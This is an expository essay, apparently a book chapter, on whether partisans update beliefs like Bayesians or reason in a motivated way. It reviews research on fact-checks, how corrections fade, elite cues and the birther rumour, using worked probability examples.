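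Suppose a reader's guess on some scale is 0, with a variance of 1, and a message puts the value at 10, with a variance of 9. Bayes' rule gives the message a weight of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, so his guess moves to 1. He now thinks it practically impossible that the truth is as high as 10, and if a researcher asks, he will call the message unconvincing, even though he gave it exactly the weight the rule requires. Low ratings of uncongenial studies therefore do not establish bias. Lord and colleagues themselves conceded that people with strong prior beliefs may be right to play down new information.

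Polarization is harder to reconcile with Bayesian reasoning, because in this simple model everyone moves towards the message. Gerber and Green allowed for two exceptions. First, people may want different things. Reading a study of deterrence and a study of wrongful executions could move a voter who fears murder towards supporting the death penalty and a voter who fears judicial error away from it. Second, people may disagree about which of two conflicting reports is more precise. Gerber and Green doubted that this second exception explained the laboratory results, because the experimenters had varied which method went with which finding. They also considered the evidence for polarization thin. They found only three studies with before-and-after measures that reported it, and one of those compared 11 Christian believers with 8 non-believers.

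### Three decades of presidential approval

Gerber and Green looked for evidence outside the laboratory, in Gallup's figures on presidential approval from 1953 to 1988. Approval among Democrats and Republicans rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.77 between their yearly changes. If a perceptual screen let good news about a president through to his own party and blocked the bad, the parties should have drifted apart as events unfolded.

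They also used independents, who have no party to defend, as a benchmark. When approval changed among independents, it changed about 1.1 times as much among partisans, measured in log odds. If partisans resisted unwelcome news, this ratio should have been clearly smaller in years when independents moved against the partisans' party. It was smaller by 0.13 for Democrats and by 0.01 for Republicans, and neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero.

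However, the test uses only 29 yearly changes, so its margin of error is wide. Democrats could have discounted bad news by as much as two fifths without the test detecting it. Gerber and Green also conceded that the United States might be an easy case because of its "famously narrow band of ideological variation", a description few people would accept now.

### Bartels and the missing convergence

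Bartels (2002), in *Beyond the Running Tally*, accepted both the Bayesian standard and the parallel trends, but argued that the trends are evidence against unbiased learning. Suppose two readers, at 0 and 4, are equally sure of their views and give a message at 10 a weight of one half. The reader at 0 moves five points, to 5, and the reader at 4 moves three, to 7. The gap shrinks from four points to two because the reader further from the message moves more, even though the message lies beyond both.

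In general, the gap between equally sure readers shrinks to (1 − *w*) times its previous size, whichever way the news points. Unbiased partisans would move roughly in parallel only if the news were so extreme that their starting difference hardly mattered. If they move in parallel after less extreme news, something must be widening the gap about as fast as the evidence narrows it.

To measure that push, Bartels needed the same people's opinions at different times. The American National Election Studies had interviewed 1,060 people in the autumn of 1990, the summer of 1991 and the autumn of 1992, and another 759 people three times during 1980. To these data he fitted the equation

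opinion now = α + λ × earlier opinion + β × earlier party identification

Here λ is the share of the earlier opinion that survives and corresponds to 1 − *w*. The remaining terms represent the effect of news, where α is the effect on a pure independent and β is the part that varies with party. If Democrats and Republicans interpret events the same way, β should be zero. Bartels also corrected for random error in survey answers, which would otherwise make old opinions look less durable than they are and exaggerate the effect of party.

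Bartels's main illustration is approval of the elder George Bush's handling of the economy, scored from −1 (strong disapproval) to +1 (strong approval). Both parties turned sharply against Bush between 1991 and 1992, but the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats, which was 0.73 in 1990 and 0.84 in 1991, was still 0.83 in 1992. For the last period, Bartels estimated λ (the weight on earlier opinion) at 0.62, α (the effect of news common to everyone) at −0.54 and β (the difference made by party) at 0.155. Party identification also runs from −1 to +1, so the same 16 months of news contributed −0.38 to a strong Republican's rating and −0.69 to a strong Democrat's. In the previous period λ was 0.87. If party had made no difference to how people read the news in either period, the gap of 0.73 would have shrunk to 0.73 × 0.87 × 0.62, or about 0.40, less than half the gap in the 1992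 survey.

Bartels made 92 such estimates, some for subgroups of the same respondents. The topics ranged from people's own finances to whether Ronald Reagan was hungry for power. In 83 of the 92, β had the sign expected from partisan bias. In the main Bush examples, β was similar in size among well-informed and poorly informed people, so partisanship was not just a shortcut for people who had missed the news.

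### Tastes, facts and guesses

Bartels's inference depends on what the ratings measure. Suppose a Republican and a Democrat agree about what Bush did, but the Republican likes that sort of policy more. When the economy worsens, both lower their ratings by the same amount, so the gap between them stays constant even though neither is biased. This is the same as the lunch argument, and Bartels granted that it could explain some of his results.

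Differences in taste explain other disagreements badly. In 1980 the parties disagreed about whether Jimmy Carter was "knowledgeable", and Bartels estimates that more than half of that disagreement would have disappeared within eight months if partisans had interpreted the campaign in the same way. He points out that to attribute this to taste, we would have to suppose that Democrats and Republicans had different ideas of what it means to be knowledgeable, and that each candidate happened to fit his own party's idea.

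Differences in taste are even less likely to explain disagreement about facts. A 1988 survey asked whether inflation had got better or worse since 1980. Inflation had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%, yet more than half of strong Democrats said it had got worse, compared with 13% of strong Republicans. In 2000, after eight years under Bill Clinton, strong Republicans were less likely than strong Democrats to say that the budget deficit had shrunk.

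These answers show that partisans believed different things, or said they did, but not how anyone responded to news, because Bartels had no earlier answers to compare them with. A Democrat who never followed the inflation figures, and knew only that a president he disliked had been in office for eight years, might have guessed that things had got worse. Gerber and Green expected such guesses from Bayesians who lack information. In *Voting*, a classic 1954 election study, people tended to assume that their favoured candidate shared their opinions, but those who had followed more of the campaign described the candidates' positions more accurately.

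Bartels also thought that Gerber and Green had treated "Bayesian", "unbiased" and "rational" as the same thing. He agreed that a Democrat may have good reason to doubt evidence of a Democratic scandal, but he considered that doubt a bias even if it was rational. A person can obey Bayes' rule and still come close to delusion, as did the committed communists who interpreted the Hungarian revolt according to party orthodoxy.

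### Why learning need not bring agreement

In *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (2009), Bullock answered that Bayesians need not agree more as they learn. Bartels had derived convergence for observers who are equally sure of their prior beliefs, but real partisans may not be.

The readers again start at 0 and 4, and the message is again at 10. This time the reader at 0 is sure of his view, so he gives the message a weight of 0.1 and moves to 1. The reader at 4 is unsure, gives it a weight of two thirds and moves to 8. The gap between them grows from four points to seven, although both followed the formula, thought the message equally precise and moved towards it.

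If more messages arrive at 10, the sure reader slowly catches up, but the gap does not fall below its original four points until the thirteenth message. Political conditions seldom stay the same for that long. When the quantity itself changes, as the state of the economy does, old evidence becomes less informative, and the right weight for a new report depends on how fast one thinks things are changing. Suppose two readers both start at 0. One expects slow change and always gives a new report a weight of 0.1, while the other expects fast change and gives it 0.5. After three reports at 10, they are at 2.7 and 8.75. They have seen the same evidence but now differ by about six points, and a gap can open again each time conditions change.

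Philosophers have reached similar conclusions in more abstract settings. Nielsen and Stewart show in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* that two ideally rational people can move further apart in their opinions after learning the same facts. Even unlimited shared evidence does not guarantee that they will avoid this divergence.

Unequal certainty can produce parallel movement, but it is less clear that it explains the parallel movement of partisans in Bartels's surveys. If the reader at 0 gives a message a weight of 0.3 and the reader at 4 gives it 0.5, a message at 10 moves each of them three points. But a message at −6 would move them to −1.8 and −1, almost closing the gap. For two parties to move in parallel through good news and bad, the party further from the news would have to be the more certain one every time. That would be a strange coincidence over 35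 years of approval ratings. Differences in taste seem a better explanation of parallel approval, though they don't explain the answers about inflation. Some of Bartels's β may still reflect unequal certainty, because he let λ differ between well-informed and poorly informed people but not between Democrats and Republicans.

Bullock found that most partisans are not Bayesians, but that their reactions to new information come surprisingly close to the Bayesian ideal.

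### How a fact-checker loses a believer's trust

Unequal certainty can explain why some people change their minds slowly, but not why they believe one source and dismiss another. For corrections, trust in the source matters more. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is 80% likely to be true, and a fact-checker denies it. He thinks she is equally likely to be reliable, in which case she is always right, or unreliable, in which case she denies every claim. She was certain to deny the claim if it is false, but had only a 50% chance of denying it if it is true, because a reliable fact-checker would have confirmed it. The likelihood ratio is therefore ½, so his odds that the claim is true fall from 4:1 to 2:1, and his belief falls to 67%.

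The denial also changes his opinion of her. Beforehand, he saw a 10% chance that she was reliable and would deny the claim (50% × 20%), and a 50% chance that she was a hack and would deny it. The total chance of a denial was therefore 60%, so the probability that she is reliable is now 10/60, or 17%. When she denies a second, unrelated claim that he also holds at 80%, her denial is 5/6 as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so his belief in it drops only to 77%.

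A sceptic who thinks each claim is 20% likely, and who also starts by giving the fact-checker a 50% chance of being reliable, ends up with a very different opinion of the fact-checker.

| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in each claim at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Belief in the first claim after she denies it | 67% | 11% |
| Trust in her after that denial | 17% | 44% |
| Belief in the second claim after she denies it | 77% | 12% |

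Her second denial shifts the sceptic's log odds about three times as much as the believer's. An observer who began watching at this point would see the believer dismiss a correction that his opponent accepts, and might well suspect motivated reasoning, although the two readers differ only in what they believed at the start.

The second denial also lowers the believer's trust in the fact-checker to 4%. Her first verdict therefore deserves less credit, and his belief in the first claim rises from 67% to 77%. The second fact-check has partly undone the first correction, even though he made no mistake in his reasoning. To persuade him, she would need to give a verdict that a hack would never give. If she confirmed a single claim, even one unrelated to the other two, he would know that she was reliable and would have to abandon both of his false beliefs.

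### When the same evidence moves people apart

The believer and the sceptic moved in the same direction, but two Bayesians can also move in opposite directions. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when this can happen. In their simplest example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing White and concludes that Jones is stronger.

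Two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis must update their beliefs in the same direction, whatever their priors. Their beliefs can move apart only if the evidence also depends on something else they disagree about, such as who is playing White or whether a source is honest.

Jern and colleagues use this to reinterpret the 1979 death penalty experiment. Suppose each student assumed that researchers tend to find what they already believe, and that most researchers disagreed with him. A supporter of the death penalty would then attribute the study against deterrence to its researchers' prior beliefs, but find the study in favour more convincing because it seemed to contradict its researchers' beliefs. An opponent would reason in the same way about the opposite studies, so reading both could strengthen each student's original view. This account shows that the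 students could have been rational, but doesn't establish that they were. It also requires each side to believe that most experts disagree with it, which cannot be true for both.

People do reason somewhat like this when no party is involved. In *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated an experiment by Jern and colleagues with 314 American adults. Participants judged which of two types of disease a patient had. Each type had two variants, and a graph of past cases made one type more likely, at 65%. Two imperfect tests then disagreed. The first named the common variant of the likelier type, and the second named the rare variant of the less likely type. Since at most one could be right, a Bayesian should have trusted the first and become 83% confident in the likelier type. People who had seen the opposite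 graph should have read the same two results as support for the opposite diagnosis.

After these results, 45% of participants became more confident in their initial view, compared with 31% in a control group whose results favoured neither type. But the average rise in confidence was no larger than in the control group. People moved apart less than they would have under Bayes' rule, and Gelpí and colleagues could best reproduce participants' answers with a model in which people consider only two possibilities at a time. Such mental limits may help explain why researchers find it so hard to produce polarization, even where it would be reasonable.

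### Corrections from partisan fact-checkers

It can be rational for people to give less weight to a fact-checker who favours the other party, at least when she is more likely to condemn true claims that favour their side. Suppose a checker condemns 90% of false claims, whichever party they favour, 10% of true claims that favour her own party and 50% of true claims that favour the other. If a reader is 80% confident of a claim that favours his party, his confidence should fall to 31% when his own side's checker condemns it, but only to 69% when the other side's checker does.

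Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference of this kind in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*. They showed 216 American liberals and conservatives 12 political headlines, half of them false, as Facebook posts and asked them to rate the accuracy of each from 1 to 7. Some participants saw no warnings, while others saw warnings on the false headlines from either a "Blue Fact-Checker" or a "Red Fact-Checker". An introduction explained that the Blue one leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false, and that the Red one did the opposite.

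Without a warning, people rated false headlines that suited their side 4.24 on average. The average fell to 2.64 with a warning from their own side's fact-checker and to 2.81 with one from the other side's, so neither warning backfired. The difference between the two warnings was too small to distinguish from chance.

These results show much less discounting than the distrust account predicts, though there are ways to reconcile them. A checker can choose her targets in a partisan way and still judge each one accurately, in which case her verdicts deserve full weight. The introduction said that the checker habitually condemned the other side's statements, but not that her verdicts were wrong. The two checkers were also invented and had no history, whereas the believer in the example came to distrust his fact-checker by watching her deny things he believed. Conservatives may trust a real newspaper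 that has contradicted them for twenty years much less than an unfamiliar checker with a blue icon.

One of the findings does look Bayesian. Conservatives already doubted false headlines that suited liberals, rating them 2.45 on average. A warning from the liberal-leaning checker lowered this to 1.73, whereas one from the conservative-leaning checker had no clear effect. People can reasonably give more weight to checkers who condemn claims that help their own side. Yet liberals did not show this pattern, and earlier research on such unlikely sources is mixed. Lee and colleagues cite work by Adam Berinsky in which unlikely sources were better at countering political rumours, and an experiment by Briony Swire and others in which the party behind a correction of Donald Trump's claims made little difference.

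### What the Bayesian defence costs

Bullock concludes that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. However, a theorist can make Bayes' rule fit almost any pattern of opinion by choosing freely how certain people are, how much they trust their sources and how fast they think the world changes. A good fit therefore cannot establish whether people are biased. *Rational Irrationality*, a study of polarization over climate change, fitted Bayesian networks, which are maps of how beliefs bear on one another, to experimental data. Such a fit can show which background beliefs would make people's responses rational, but a researcher still has to find out whether people held those beliefs before they saw the evidence.

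Defenders of the motivational view reply that some experiments are harder to explain by Bayesian reasoning than others. *Partisan bias and its discontents*, which answers critics of the meta-analysis by Ditto et al., says that Ditto et al. deliberately chose the studies least vulnerable to a Bayesian explanation. Whether any experimental design can rule out that explanation entirely is a separate question.

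People may also really do some things that violate Bayes' rule. Henderson and Gebharter, in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, observe that prior opinions should play some part in how people take in evidence, so a charge of bias has to mean that they play too large a part or the wrong kind of part. The fact-checker example shows what the wrong kind might be. Bayes' rule allows the believer to lower his trust in the fact-checker from 50% to 17% because of her denial. But if he then uses the lower figure to judge the same denial, he counts his prior belief twice and ends at 77% instead of 67%. This mistake is easy to make, and to an observer it looks just like a slightly lower opinion of fact-checkers.

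A standard Bayesian cannot expect his own beliefs to move, on average, in a particular direction. Before the fact-checker spoke, the believer saw a 60% chance of a denial, which would lower his confidence to 67%, and a 40% chance of a confirmation, which would raise it to 100%. The average of these is 80%, where he started. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that political life often violates it, because people sort themselves into like-minded groups and their beliefs then evolve in predictable ways. Someone who moves to a town where nearly everyone votes the same way can often foresee which way his own opinions will go. Dorst doubts that polarization is mainly irrational, so he treats these violations as a problem for rational models to solve. To test for violations, a researcher would have to ask people in advance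 where they expect their beliefs to end up, because an outsider who knows the facts can predict how even a perfect Bayesian's beliefs will move.

### Whether the distrust is itself motivated

Bayes' rule did not require the believer to start with an even chance that the fact-checker was reliable. Had he started at 10%, her denial would have lowered his confidence only from 80% to 78%. If he chose the lower figure because it is more comfortable to think that fact-checkers are unreliable, then a motive has protected his belief, even though every later step follows Bayes' rule. Kahan thinks politically motivated reasoning works in much this way. In his experiment, people doubted experts whose conclusions were unwelcome, as this view would predict.

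But the believer in the example also trusted a source less because he disagreed with its conclusion, even though he had no motive to reject it. Someone who is confident that the climate is warming has some reason to think less of a scientist who denies it. The experts experiment therefore does not show on its own whether people distrust a source because they dislike what it reports or because they think it is false.

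Gelpí and colleagues tried to separate the two by adding a motive to their task. They gave 1,206 people puzzles like the one about diseases, set in the participants' home states. In one, participants had to judge whether human activity or natural geology had made a lake acidic. For half the participants, one possible answer would mean a 5% increase in their taxes. This had no detectable effect on how they changed their beliefs after seeing the test results. Their initial beliefs did differ by politics, with liberals and moderates more inclined than conservatives to blame human activity for acidic lakes and soil, regardless of what the introductory graph showed. A possible tax increase in an invented story is a weak motive compared with party loyalty, and Gelpí and colleagues call their findings about initial beliefs preliminary. Still, the findings suggest that wishes and loyalties may have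 much of their effect before a correction arrives, by shaping what people already believe and whom they already trust.

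## The case that corrections work but fade and rarely reach believers

The motivational and Bayesian explanations are both about how people respond to a correction they have read. In his article on backfire effects, Nyhan argues that reading a correction usually makes people's beliefs more accurate. He thinks misperceptions persist mostly because many believers never see a correction, and those who do tend to drift back, partly because politicians and media they trust keep making the claim. If he is right, the poll in which 42% of Americans thought that troops had found weapons in Iraq is poor evidence of stubbornness, since many of those people may not have read a correction for years, if ever.

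### How much an average correction achieves

A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments. Because the experiments use different scales, researchers usually convert each result to *d*. This is the difference between the average answers of people who saw a correction and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. In *Fact-Checking*, Walter, Cohen and colleagues (2020) combined 30 studies of political fact-checks, with 20,963 participants in total, and found an average *d* of 0.29. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read a fact-check ended up more accurate than about 61% of those who did not.

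Fact-checks had a smaller effect when they addressed campaign statements, rebutted only part of a claim, or included a "truth scale", a graphic rating from true to false. Participants' existing beliefs, ideology and knowledge also weakened the effect substantially. Both the motivational and Bayesian views predict this.

Such averages depend heavily on which groups are compared. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin reported that attempts to debunk science-related misinformation, on subjects such as vaccines and climate change, were on average unsuccessful (*d* = 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero). Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this estimate pooled two different quantities. The first is how much a correction helped, measured by comparing people who read a falsehood and its correction with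 people who read only the falsehood. The second is how much harm remained, measured by comparing the corrected readers with people who never saw the falsehood. Chan and Albarracin had given the second quantity a minus sign and averaged it with the first.

Suppose a falsehood raises belief from 3 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and a correction brings it back to 4. The correction's effect (−1) and the falsehood's remaining effect (+1) average to zero, even though the correction undid half of the falsehood's original effect.

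In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) replied that they had never said corrections do nothing. They had pooled the two quantities because only 28% of the experiments measured both, and pooling let them use the rest. They estimated the first quantity alone at 0.39, far below the 1.14 to 1.33 that an earlier meta-analysis by Chan and others had found for misinformation in general. Even 0.39 may be too high, because the pattern of results suggests that researchers tend not to publish studies in which a correction failed. Chan and Albarracin also quote Walter and colleagues, who say that the effects of fact-checking "gradually become negligible" as experiments come to resemble real life.

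So corrections work, but modestly. These averages don't show whether people moved as far as Bayes' rule requires.

### Opposed groups that move together

Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, checked whether average effects hid a party whose members did not respond to new information. He found no such party in a large set of randomized experiments, including those he had run with Guess. He argues that people from opposed groups respond to the same facts and arguments in the same direction and by similar amounts. The changes are small, typically about five percentage points after someone reads an article or watches an advertisement.

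In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby had some participants read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, proposed a flat income tax of 14.5%. They then asked all participants how much they favoured a flat tax on a scale from 1 to 7. In a sample of 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. In a sample of 518 policy professionals, the increases were 0.52 and 0.29.

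Democrats moved towards a Republican senator's plan, but in the online group they moved only half as far as Republicans did, a difference that chance would seldom produce. Coppock considers such differences mild because both parties moved the same way. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), an online discussion of the book, the political scientist John Sides asked whether one party moving two or three times as far as the other is still parallel movement or is motivated reasoning.

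Two parties can disagree indefinitely if corrections shift their beliefs by the same amount. If 50% of one party and 20% of the other believe a false claim, and a correction lowers both figures by ten points, the gap is still 30 points. Someone who looked only at the gap would conclude that nobody had learned anything. Because the gap can persist, Diana Mutz, another critic, wondered how Coppock's findings could give any hope of consensus.

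### Obama's birth certificate

The best-known case of a correction that faded concerns the claim that Obama was born abroad. YouGov polled Americans just before and just after he released his long-form birth certificate in April 2011, and three more times in 2012. The table gives the results, from *Birthers aren't going anywhere* (YouGov, 2012).

| Date of poll | Said Obama was born in the US | Said he was not | Not sure |
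|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011, before the release | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| April 2011, after the release | 67% | 13% | 20% |
| January 2012 | 59% | 17% | 24% |
| July 2012 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| September 2012 | 59% | 21% | 19% |

The release of Obama's birth certificate persuaded many of the people whom a motivational account would expect to resist it. Among Republicans and independents who leaned Republican, the share who accepted that he was born in the United States rose from 30% to 47%, according to YouGov's *Birthers are back* (2012). But by July 2012 the share among the public as a whole had fallen back to its level before the release, according to YouGov's *Birthers are still back* (2012). The September figure was four points higher, which is near the limit of what chance alone produces in polls of 1,000 people. More people also rejected outright the claim that he was born in the United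 States in the 2012 polling than before the release.

Nyhan told FiveThirtyEight in *The Birther Myth Stuck Around For Years* (2021) that other events had produced the same pattern, with false belief dipping while news coverage reminded people of the evidence and then going back up.

### How quickly the effect fades in experiments

Polls taken months apart cannot separate forgetting from fresh persuasion, and 2012 was an election year. Experiments can separate them better by surveying the same people again. In *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* (2022), Carey and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, showed fact-checks to people in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. False beliefs fell immediately in all three countries. In follow-up surveys of the American and British participants, the improvement disappeared within weeks, even among people who had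 seen fact-checks repeatedly.

The immediate effect was largest among the people most prone to the false beliefs, including supporters of conservative leaders, people inclined to believe conspiracy theories and people with little trust in health institutions, according to Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022). Part of this difference is arithmetic, because the same correction moves a reader whose belief starts at 50% by more percentage points than one whose belief starts at 10%. Still, under either of the other explanations, people who distrust health institutions should have given these fact-checks less weight, and there is little sign that they did.

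Other experiments have found slower decay. Coppock estimates that a third to a half of the original effect remains after ten days, and he found no further loss in the one study where he checked again after 30 days. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) cites 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the effects lasted more than two weeks. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation and has an interest in this result, but the result doesn't conflict with that of Carey and colleagues. Two weeks is short compared with the years that some misperceptions last.

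Forgetting can also look like bias. The reader who thinks the correction is right three times out of four falls from 80% to 57% after reading it. If he later forgets half the strength of that evidence, measured in log odds, he returns to about 70%. The cautious reader and the biased reader in the earlier example also ended at 70%, so a researcher who interviewed all three only after a delay could not tell them apart.

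### Politicians who repeat the claim

A fact-check usually appears once, while a politician may repeat a claim for years. Political scientists call such signals from leaders elite cues, and Nyhan thinks they often overwhelm corrections. One of his examples is the false claim about "death panels", which Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, made popular during the debate over Obama's health reform. Lawmakers then dropped a provision to pay for voluntary consultations about end-of-life care, although the idea had previously had bipartisan support.

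A reader who follows Bayes' rule could return to his old belief in this way without forgetting anything. Suppose the correction has taken him to 57%, and a politician he considers equally reliable then says that the claim is true. Her statement triples his odds, which puts him back at 80%. If she repeats it the next day, he learns nothing new and should stay at 80%. Andrew Little made a similar point in the discussion of Coppock's book, suggesting that hearing their party's position again may have only a limited effect on people who already know it. If the twentieth repetition still raises belief, it probably does so by reminding people of the claim or making it familiar.

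Most of the evidence for elite cues is correlational. Americans who follow politics closely are the most divided over climate change, and they are also the most likely to hear what their party's leaders say about it. By contrast, most Americans question the safety of genetically modified food, despite the scientific consensus that it is safe, but when Nyhan wrote there was no consistent gap between the parties. This suggests that leaders can make a misperception partisan, but that a misperception can also become common without them.

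Nyhan also points out that national Republican politicians largely stopped attacking gay marriage as it became more popular. The share of Americans who thought it would undermine the traditional family fell from 56% in 2003 to 46% in 2013. Here the politicians may have been following the public. Many Americans say they changed their views because they knew someone who was gay.

A leader's retraction of a claim provides a better test. Donald Trump, who had promoted the story about Obama's birthplace, disavowed it in September 2016. HuffPost and YouGov then asked half of a sample where Obama was born, and told the other half about Trump's statement before asking. The reminder made little difference, which Nyhan called discouraging at the time, although he says in his later article that the disavowal seemed to help. The disavowal may have helped even though the reminder didn't, since many people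 in the first half had presumably already heard the news. Any benefit was limited. In a 2020 YouGov poll that FiveThirtyEight cites, 34% of Americans and 56% of Republicans still thought it probably or definitely true that Obama was born in Kenya.

Nyhan concludes that fact-checkers should put more effort into deterring politicians from making misleading claims. He cites a field experiment in which researchers reminded some state legislators that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Those legislators were less likely to make claims that fact-checkers or others publicly questioned.

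### Fact-checks that miss their readers

Experimenters show a correction to every participant assigned to see it, but outside the laboratory few of the people who need a correction find it. Fewer than half of the Americans who visited an untrustworthy news site in the weeks before the 2016 election also visited one of the main national fact-checking sites. According to research that Nyhan cites, only 3% of those who read an article that a fact-checker had examined also read the fact-check.

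With so small an audience, even a powerful correction would barely change average belief. Suppose a fact-check lowers belief by 20 percentage points among those who read it. If 3% of the false article's readers see the fact-check, average belief among all the article's readers falls by 0.6 points. If Coppock's estimates of decay apply, only 0.2 to 0.3 points of that drop remain ten days later. A poll of 1,000 people, with a margin of error of about three points, could not detect either change.

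Rebuttals of the most prominent falsehoods get more coverage, but so do the rumours themselves. In Garrett's survey of Americans just after the 2008 election, reported in *Genesis of the birther rumor*, 91% had heard that Obama was a Muslim, while 55% had heard some suggestion that this might be false. For the rumour that he was not a natural-born citizen, the figures were 59% and 30%. Even if everyone who heard a rebuttal had accepted it, many people would have heard only the rumour.

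Most Americans don't get their news solely from like-minded sources, and only a minority read untrustworthy sites heavily. Before the 2016 election, such sites made up about a fifth of what people with the most conservative news diets read. Nyhan suggests that these readers, who follow politics closely, may be especially influential in conversation. If so, the sites' claims could spread well beyond their audience.

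### Memory, familiarity and lack of effort

Even people who remember a correction may keep using the retracted information. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet held cans of paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the retraction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire.

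This kind of persistence needs no partisan motive, since no one has a political stake in an imaginary warehouse. *Misinformation and Its Correction* makes the same point about people without strong prior attitudes. One common explanation is that a bare retraction leaves a gap in the story, and people prefer a complete story. Corrections that supply another cause do tend to work better. Nyhan and Reifler tested political corrections of this kind and found that they made people's beliefs more accurate.

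Familiarity is another possible cause. People tend to rate a headline as more accurate when they have seen it before, because they take recognition as a sign of truth. Someone who has forgotten a fact-check may still find the claim familiar.

In *Lazy, not biased* (2019), the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argue that people often believe false headlines because they don't think enough. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. People who did well on the test were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their own side. If reflection mainly helped people defend what they wanted to believe, high scorers should have been worse at spotting false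 headlines that suited their side.

High scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways, such as education. But Nyhan also cites research in which people encouraged to deliberate believed fewer false headlines than people who answered at once. He suggests that the effect of deliberation may depend on the type of material. People tend to judge social media headlines quickly, whereas a full article on a heated subject may give them both a reason and the means to argue back. This could explain why the Americans who know the most science are also the most divided over climate change.

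*Spotting False News and Doubting True News* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) averaged the results of 67 publications on how people judge news. It found no evidence that whether a story suited people's politics affected discernment, which is how much more accurate they rate true news than false news. But people were more sceptical overall of news that didn't suit their politics. Both results can hold because if someone rates every such story one point lower, true or false, the difference between his ratings of true and false stories stays the same. A study that measures only discernment can therefore miss a political bias, although the lower ratings could also come from prior beliefs.

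Lack of effort explains how people acquire false beliefs better than it explains why they keep them after reading a clear correction. It may also partly explain why people drift back to those beliefs after a correction, since someone who never thought hard about a fact-check has less to remember.

### A false belief as an excuse

Motives other than party loyalty may also lead people to resist correction. Flynn and Krupnikov (2019), in *Misinformation and the Justification of Socially Undesirable Preferences*, suggested that people keep a false belief when it excuses something they would be ashamed to admit. A prejudiced voter who does not want to support a black candidate of his own party needs another reason to reject him, and a false allegation of corruption gives him one. If the candidate belongs to the other party, the voter already has a respectable reason to reject him and can accept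 the correction.

To test this, they gave 1,031 Americans a news item that accused a legislator of arranging a tax loophole for a corporate donor. The item described him as a member of either the participant's own party or the other one, and a photograph showed him as black or white. Some participants also read a correction, which said that another legislator had introduced the change and that the company had never given the accused man money. Participants then rated the accused legislator from 1 to 7. Questions at the end of the survey identified participants with negative racial attitudes.

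Among these prejudiced participants, the correction raised the rating of a white candidate from their own party by 1.35 points and that of a black candidate from the other party by 1.07. It changed the rating of a black candidate from their own party by only 0.18, which could easily be chance. Participants without such attitudes responded about equally to black and white candidates from their own party.

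| Average rating of own party's candidate by prejudiced participants (1 to 7) | Allegation only | Allegation and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Black candidate | 3.78 | 3.96 |
| White candidate | 3.03 | 4.38 |

The full ratings fit the theory less well. When the allegation went uncorrected, prejudiced participants rated the black candidate 0.75 points higher than the white candidate who faced the same allegation. If they wanted an excuse to reject him, they should have used the allegation then. This gap accounts for most of the difference between the two effects. The ratings are imprecise, however, because the eight groups included only 333 prejudiced participants in total. Flynn and Krupnikov also asked how much participants liked the candidate but did not report whether they believed the allegation, so some may have accepted the correction and still not wanted to support him.

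### Accepted facts and unchanged opinions

People often accept a correction without changing the opinion that the false claim seemed to support. Szewach, Reifler and Oscarsson, in *Is Resistance Futile?*, conclude that corrections make factual beliefs more accurate, but that there is little evidence they affect people's preferences or behaviour.

One reason is that partisans can accept the same facts and interpret them differently. In *Same Facts, Different Interpretations* (2007), Brian Gaines, James Kuklinski and their co-authors found that as the number of American deaths in the Iraq war rose, Democrats and Republicans both adjusted their beliefs about it but disagreed about whether the losses were large. They also gave different explanations of why nobody had found weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, Martin Bisgaard found that British partisans came to agree during the financial crisis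 that the economy was doing badly, but then disagreed about how far the government was responsible.

When Nyhan, Reifler, Porter and Wood corrected Trump's statement about crime, his supporters' beliefs became more accurate but they liked him no less. Their reaction may have been reasonable, because a voter who favours a candidate for his policies on taxes and judges learns little about either from one wrong statistic, and may already have assumed that politicians exaggerate. Nyhan notes that a record of many false statements harms a politician more than a fact-check of a single statement does.

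Unchanged opinions can help a misperception last, because a voter who stays loyal to the same politicians after a correction will probably keep listening to them and hear the claim again.

### Longer and more personal corrections

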